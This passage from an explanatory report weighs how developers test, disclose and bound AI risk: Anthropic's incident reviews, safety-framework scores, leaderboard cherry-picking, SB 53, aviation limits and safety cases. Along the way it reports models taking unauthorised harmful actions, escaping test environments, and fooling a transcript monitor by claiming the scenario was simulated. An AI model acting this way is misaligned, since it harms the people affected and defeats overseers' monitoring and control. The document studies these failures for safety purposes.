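In its first search, Anthropic examined about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the transcripts came from several models and the simulation used an automated tester that tried to provoke misbehaviour. Still, they fit the concentrated model, whose failures depend on rare triggers.

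Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of simulated runs. They did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is unsure how worrying these rates are.

The review also says that Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 before choosing one to release. The first learned from tasks meant to teach appropriate limits, such as an impossible task that rewarded the model for accepting failure. The second version's training left out these tasks and penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now thinks removing the tasks was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misalignment.

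OpenAI had made a similar decision about GPT-4o. In both cases, there was clear evidence that people preferred one version and only vague evidence that it was less safe. A difference within the usual variation is weak evidence of harm, but it isn't evidence that the versions are equally safe. If a developer treats every unclear result as a pass, noisier tests make it easier to release the more popular version.

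Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents. One monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's written claim that everything was simulated. The monitor flagged about 50% when the model's reasoning was removed.

### What safety frameworks commit developers to look for

Many large developers publish a safety framework, a document describing how they identify and manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

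The researchers used 65 weighted criteria covering four equally weighted areas, which were risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. On each criterion, a framework scored from 0%, if it did not mention the subject, to 100%, if it met the highest possible standard. Partial coverage with few details earned 25%. Commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two others reviewed all the results. The researchers published the reasoning behind each of the 780 scores.

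| What the framework should contain | Scores |
|---|---|
| A process for finding unknown kinds of risk | 0% to 10% |
| A defined risk tolerance | Below 25% for every company; the highest was Meta's 22% |
| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | 0% for every company |
| All 65 criteria | 8% to 34%, with a median of 18% |

Risk tolerance is the maximum risk a company will accept. The scores are low mainly because no framework specifies both a severity and a probability. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't state what probability of such harm is acceptable.

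Most of the frameworks cover two to four areas of risk, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and few give reasons for leaving others out. Cohere says it excludes risks from autonomous AI because research on their likelihood is still immature. That description is fair, but it also means a risk can be left out because nobody has studied it enough.

Stelling and colleagues based the near-zero scores for finding unknown risks only on commitments in developers' frameworks. In practice, OpenAI's replays of old conversations include an audit for untracked misbehaviour, and Anthropic built Petri to explore models for it. But the frameworks barely commit developers to this kind of search, so a developer could abandon it without breaking its published commitments.

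The method has other limits. A company earns points for describing a process, whether or not the process works, and the scores involve judgement. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The researchers assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, but a company that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from lacking practices that at least one competitor has already adopted.

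Competition can also weaken a framework directly. The scored version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to consider lowering its required safeguards if another developer had reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. OpenAI's framework had a similar clause.

### Publishing the best of several results

A developer can also run a good test several times and publish only the best result. This was possible on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many private versions of a model there and could publish only the highest score. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before releasing Llama 4.

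The highest of several scores is usually too high by chance. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The intervals around the two scores overlap, so the difference is unsurprising, but a company allowed to choose would still publish the higher score.

The size of the effect is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but they report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the real gain at about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, and notes that it shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. LMArena adds that any developer may test privately and that its policy had been public since March 2024. Both sides have an interest in the answer,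 because LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on it.

The gain depends heavily on how precise the scores are. If the intervals around the two identical copies' scores are standard 95% intervals, each score has a typical error of about 10 points. The best of 27 identical models would then score about 20 points too high on average. More votes would reduce this gain, as LMArena argues.

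Chatbot Arena measures which answers users prefer, so the study doesn't show that developers hide bad safety results. But the same statistics apply to safety tests. Suppose the developer in the running example has 20 versions with the same failure rate, tests each one 10,000 times, and publishes the result for one version because it had no failures. A reader who doesn't know about the other 19 would calculate a 95% upper bound of 3 in 10,000, but the correct bound is about 6 in 10,000, or 6,000 failures a day.

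A safety score is also less likely to be corrected, because a score in a system card stays the same unless someone repeats the test, whereas Chatbot Arena keeps collecting votes after a model's release. Even so, publishing the best of 20 results only doubles the bound here. Leaving out a hazard is worse, because the remaining tests put no bound on its failure rate.

Some developers publish less than they promised. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI had committed to sharing its evaluations but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results.

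### Why developers choose their own tests and keep them private

Developers have good reasons to do much of the testing themselves. They know what changed in a new model, can examine its internals, and can test it months before anyone else has access. They also have good reasons to keep some details secret, since published prompts can end up in the next model's training data and a detailed account of a successful attack can help others repeat it.

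The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced models, notes that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Without shared technical standards, these organisations' results are also hard to compare.

Outside testing can cause harm. Testers often need a model with reduced safeguards to find out what it can do, and all four of Anthropic's incidents began in a partner's test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

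Fast disclosure can also be inaccurate. In July 2026, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning repeatedly referred to a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models were also misaligned. It attributes the mistake partly to wanting to disclose the incidents quickly.

These arguments justify keeping prompts and attack methods private, at least for a while. They are much weaker reasons for withholding the list of hazards tested, the numbers of prompts and attempts, the exact model version or the number of failures. Those details would help readers interpret a result and usually be of little use to an attacker.

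### Outside testers, bounties and forecasts

Developers can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm). The evaluators need adequate access, which can include a model's activations, its written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards.

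A developer is exempt if its model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exemption could apply often because so few organisations are qualified.

After the incidents, Anthropic asked its testing partners to isolate their test environments, confirm that every task has a solution, state clearly what the model may and may not do, and monitor runs as they happen. These precautions are sensible, but they remove some of the conditions that exposed the problem. Tests with only solvable tasks and clear rules can't show what a model does when a task is impossible or ambiguous. Anthropic now studies those cases in simulation, where a model may behave differently because it correctly concludes that the situation isn't real.

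Anthropic also signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the incidents. METR can see transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred, and it can question employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement was initially for eight weeks, with an option to extend. This access lets outsiders look for problems that the developer didn't think to ask about, although here they received it only after the harm had occurred.

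Bounties, which reward people for finding failures, let outsiders choose the prompts and the number of attempts. They also bring in more varied attackers, which matters because most participants in Gray Swan's public contest found no failures. But whoever offers the reward still decides what counts as a failure, so a bounty for getting a model to give weapons instructions would not have paid anyone for reporting that GPT-4o was too agreeable.

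A developer can also register a forecast before release and later publish how it compared with the results, as OpenAI did for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. This makes it harder to drop a category after seeing a bad result. OpenAI's comparison included its forecast for calculator hacking, which was badly wrong. But a forecast covers only the behaviours on its list. OpenAI also used its own graders and private conversations, so outsiders can't easily repeat the check.

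### What developers have to report

One company's disclosure can lead another to find its own failures. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. That disclosure prompted Anthropic's own search, which missed a fourth incident. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside organization.

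California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, makes some incident reporting compulsory. Under the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), developers of the largest models must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

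- access to or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke this

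The GPT-4o update would not qualify. Anthropic's four incidents don't seem to either, since nothing in the company's description suggests injuries or damage on that scale, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal what the models had done. The law therefore covers the most severe harms but few of the milder incidents that might give warning of them.

The EU rules may reach further. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A model breaking into a company's database might count as such a breach.

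Most of this information goes to officials. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, but the state must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027. In the EU, developers send the regulator a full report on each model. They publish summaries only when needed to reduce risks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The guide gave August 2, 2026 as the start of enforcement.

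SB 53 does require large developers to publish, before or at release, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must explain the omissions where possible and keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. An analysis for the California Legislature notes that amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is small for a large developer, defined as one with over $500 million in annual revenue.

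SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. This makes existing promises more credible, but it gives companies a reason to promise less, since a vague commitment is hard to break. The law partly counters this by requiring a developer to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days. But it sets no minimum number of tests and doesn't require outside evaluators. A developer whose framework called for 10,000 tests could run them, publish a summary showing no failures, and comply with the law while missing a failure that occurs once in a million tests.

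## Setting targets by severity and scale of use

SB 53 makes large developers follow their own frameworks but lets them choose the targets. A developer could pick a failure rate that sounds low, or decide how much harm is tolerable and work out the failure rate this allows.

### From tolerable harm to a failure rate

The expected harm in a year is a sum over failure modes:

expected harm = Σ N × pᵢ × sᵢ

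Here N is the number of conversations in the year, pᵢ is the failure rate for mode i, and sᵢ is the average harm from one such failure. The US Food and Drug Administration assesses the risk of medical devices similarly. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it combines the likelihood of a malfunction, the likelihood that the malfunction harms the patient and the number of patients exposed.

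The model in the running example has 10 million conversations a day, or 3.65 billion a year. If its developer tolerates one severe event a year, the failure rate can be at most

1 / 3,650,000,000 ≈ 2.7 in 10 billion

A one-in-a-million failure would happen 3,650 times a year. The permitted rate averages one severe event a year, which still leaves a 63% chance of at least one in any given year. For a 95% chance of a year with none, the rate must be below about 1.4 in 100 billion. These limits cover all severe failure modes combined, so if there are ten, each can average only a tenth of the limit.

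The same calculation gives looser limits for milder failures. Suppose the developer tolerates a million units of harm a year at each of three levels of severity:

| Harm per failure | Failures tolerated per year | Permitted failure rate | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 2.7 in 10,000 | 11,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.7 in 10 million | 11 million |
| 1 million | 1 | 2.7 in 10 billion | 11 billion |

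The developer's 10,000 clean tests are almost enough for the mildest level and about a million times too few for the most severe. If the number of conversations doubles, every permitted rate halves, so an unchanged model that met its target last year may miss it this year.

### Which methods could support the strictest limit

| Method | Could it support a rate below 3 in 10 billion? |
|---|---|
| Clean tests | No. They would take three years' worth of traffic. |
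| Replaying real conversations | No. OpenAI's detection floor was about 1 in 200,000. |
| Straight-line forecast | Not alone. Going from 10,000 tests to a year of traffic spans 5.6 orders of magnitude, and researchers have checked about three. |
| Importance sampling | Only for a known kind of failure on stated prompts. |
| Analysis of the model's internals | Not yet for trained models. |
| Red teaming | No, though a failure that ordinary users often trigger would disprove the claim. |
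| Design limits | Yes, for actions that they make impossible. |

Several of these methods are better at showing that a model misses the target than that it meets it. Even if a forecast of 33 severe failures a day were 100 times too high, the model would still be far over the limit.

A developer can also make the target easier to meet by changing how people use the model. Suppose the severe event is a large payment to the wrong account, and only 1% of conversations can involve payments. The permitted rate within those conversations is then 100 times higher, at 2.7 in 100 million. If a separate approval step stops 99% of wrong payments, the model can make 2.7 wrong payments per million payment conversations. About 1.1 million tests without a wrong payment could support that rate, provided they all come from payment conversations and the approval step is as reliable on this model's mistakes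 as it was in its own tests.

### How aviation ties probability to severity

Aviation regulators set limits on the failure of an aircraft's systems according to what the failure would do:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, or possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
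| Hazardous | Serious injury or death for a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Regulators derived the strictest limit from accident records. Serious accidents had happened about once in a million flight hours, and system failures had caused about a tenth of them, or about one per 10 million hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of that rate, or one per billion hours. The figure of 100 was arbitrary, but dividing by it made the limit account for the combined risk of all the failures.

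Manufacturers show that they meet this limit by analysis rather than by flying a billion hours. Engineers list what each system does and what would happen if it failed, then work out which combinations of component failures could lead to a catastrophe. Two independent components that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers can measure each component's failure rate from tests and service records, but they also have to look for causes that could disable both. In 1989, debris from a broken engine cut all three hydraulic systems of a United Airlines DC-10, and 112 people died. The rules also forbid any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

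Aviation standards require more thorough development and checking of software whose failure would do more harm. They don't assign software a failure probability, for much the same reasons that Butler and Finelli gave. At the strictest level, testers must show that each condition in a program's decisions can by itself change that decision's outcome. This method can't be applied directly to a language model, which has no such list of conditions, but it does suit the ordinary software around a model, such as a spending limit or a permission check.

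Britain's nuclear industry uses two limits for the risk of death to a member of the public. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that a risk above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Critics find this rule vague, but unlike a percentile target, it gives operators a reason to keep improving once the risk is below the upper limit.

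### Risk thresholds and loss models for AI

Koessler and colleagues propose that AI developers also set risk thresholds, which are limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a developer could require that a model not raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a certain amount of damage by more than a stated number of percentage points. The increase has to be measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

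It is harder to agree on a baseline for measuring the increase in risk. If each developer compares its model with a world that already contains its competitors' models, every release can seem to add little risk while the total keeps growing.

Risk estimates are still unreliable, so Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. A developer would choose a tolerable level of risk, map how a model's abilities could lead to the harm, and then find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. The developer can measure that ability directly. Koessler and colleagues advise against letting either the risk estimate or the risk threshold determine a release decision by itself.

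Estimating losses takes data that hardly exists for AI. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, suggests borrowing a "lookalike" distribution from a similar process, such as the failure times of older warehouse robots, and adding a small chance ε of an extreme loss Z:

F_AI(t) = (1 − ε) × F(t) + ε × F_Z(t)

F is the borrowed distribution and F_Z is a heavy-tailed one from extreme value theory. A simulation then combines all stages of a workflow, including how one failure makes another more likely, and gives the expected shortfall with and without AI.

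The result depends heavily on how experts set the tail before seeing any data. If all the extreme losses fall in the worst 1% of cases, they add about ε × (average of Z) / 0.01 to the expected shortfall at 99%. If ε is one in 10,000 and the average extreme loss is 10,000, they add about 100, which is close to the figure for Model B. In the family of distributions that Perrier suggests, a shape parameter ξ controls how heavy the tail is, and the average extreme loss is proportional to 1/(1 − ξ). Raising ξ from 0.5 to 0.9 makes that average five times larger, and at ξ = 1 it becomes infinite. The method is therefore better for comparing assumptions than for proving that a system meets a limit.

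### What developers use instead

Most developers have adopted capability thresholds without the underlying risk thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of 12 developers' policies. The EU's Code of Practice also requires developers to define their risk tiers by capability, but makes risk estimates optional.

Amazon, for example, defines its thresholds as capabilities that "could cause severe public safety risks", without giving a probability. Stelling and colleagues gave this wording no credit as a quantitative risk tolerance.

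OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, comes closer. It counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. OpenAI says it estimates both severity and probability for most of the risks the framework covers, but the framework's rules for accepting the remaining risk set no maximum probability. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a capability threshold by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and sometimes treats a threshold as reached because it can't rule out that the model has reached it.

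In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Reaching the threshold triggers stronger safeguards, but it is less clear how strong they must be, because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires only that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

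Capability thresholds are practical because testing whether a model finds security flaws is much easier than estimating the damage that attackers will do. They work less well for accidents, because a model can be no more capable than its predecessor and still send more payments to the wrong account. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns more generally that new AI safety practices often don't fit established risk management and may undermine it.

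### Combining the evidence in a safety case

No single method in the table above can support the strictest limit for everything a model might do, so a developer has to combine several. In a safety case, a developer argues that a system is safe enough for a particular use and gives evidence for each step of the argument. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries have since adopted them.

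Suppose the developer claims that its bill-paying assistant will cause a loss above $10,000 at most once a year. The argument could start with the claim that the payment software blocks transfers above that daily total unless the customer confirms them. Code review and ordinary software tests can support this claim. The argument also requires that customers notice a wrong payment before confirming it, which the developer can test by planting mistakes. A red team then looks for ways around the limit, such as changing the customer's settings. Replayed conversations show how often the model proposes wrong payments, and monitoring after release checks whether the earlier estimates were right.

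Setting the argument out this way lets a reviewer see where it is weak. If customers confirm everything without reading it, the second step fails, and more tests of the model wouldn't fix that.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) think that most AI safety cases so far have missed this purpose. Many developers argue that a finished model is safe to release because their tests found no serious problem. Aircraft, by contrast, are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and tests are only one part of the evidence for those decisions. A safety case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision the company has already made. Feakins and colleagues want developers to start the case before training and keep revising it until they retire the system.

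OpenAI has begun to move in this direction. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the protections that such a case could draw on. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), lists four layers: training the model to behave as intended, restricting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly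 on restriction and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust training alone to prevent harm.

One incident shows why a safety case has to examine each step. On September 20, an agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but that doesn't include the time people take to decide, which was most of the delay in September. OpenAI has also made the shutdown automatic when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, which removes the decision time for failures the monitor recognises.

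### Objections to numerical targets

A limit of 2.7 in 10 billion can look far more exact than the guesses it is based on. Koessler and colleagues consider unreliable estimates the main weakness of risk thresholds, because there are few past incidents to learn from. If the failure rate, the volume of risky use and the severity could each be wrong by a factor of ten, their product could be wrong by a factor of 1,000. The calculation is still useful when the gap between the estimated failure rate and the limit is larger than the possible error. A severe failure rate of one in a million is 3,650 times the developer's limit, so even an error of a factor of 1,000 wouldn't change the conclusion. When the gap is small, the estimate shouldn't be decisive.

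Companies also have a reason to produce low estimates if a release depends on them. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing a risk into steps and asking different people to estimate each one. For a biological attack, the steps could be planning the attack and acquiring, growing, preparing and releasing the agent. Dividing the work makes it harder for one person to aim for a desired answer, but the errors multiply if all the assessors are too optimistic. If five assessors each give half the true probability for their step, the combined estimate is 32 times too low. The whole calculation therefore needs outside review.

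People also disagree about how much harm is tolerable. Koessler and colleagues report that the accepted probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. Expected harm hides part of this disagreement because it treats one accident with 1,000 deaths as equal to 1,000 accidents with one death each. Many regulators set separate limits for the two. A developer can do the same, and can count deaths and financial losses separately to avoid putting a price on a life. A developer that doesn't choose a number is still making a judgement, since every release accepts some level of risk. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have the most legitimacy to set that level.

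Deliberate attacks are a harder case because they have no stable frequency. The developer can assume that an attack takes place, then set limits on its chance of success and on the damage it could do. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to do something similar by pricing hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. Such estimates can show whether a company could pay for the damage, but not whether the attack is unlikely enough to accept.

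The sum also leaves out failure modes that nobody has thought of, so the calculated harm is too low if any occur. A developer can reserve part of the permitted harm for them, as aviation regulators did in effect by assuming 100 catastrophic failures before anyone had listed them, but the size of the reserve is a guess. Limits on what a model can do are more dependable. A spending cap, for example, limits wrong payments even when nobody foresaw their cause. No such cap exists for a model that persuades a user to stop taking a necessary medicine, because it needs only words to do so. The developer depends on finding such failures quickly. A failure that happens ten times a day will have happened about 70 times if monitoring takes a week to find it, and 3,650 times if it takes a year.
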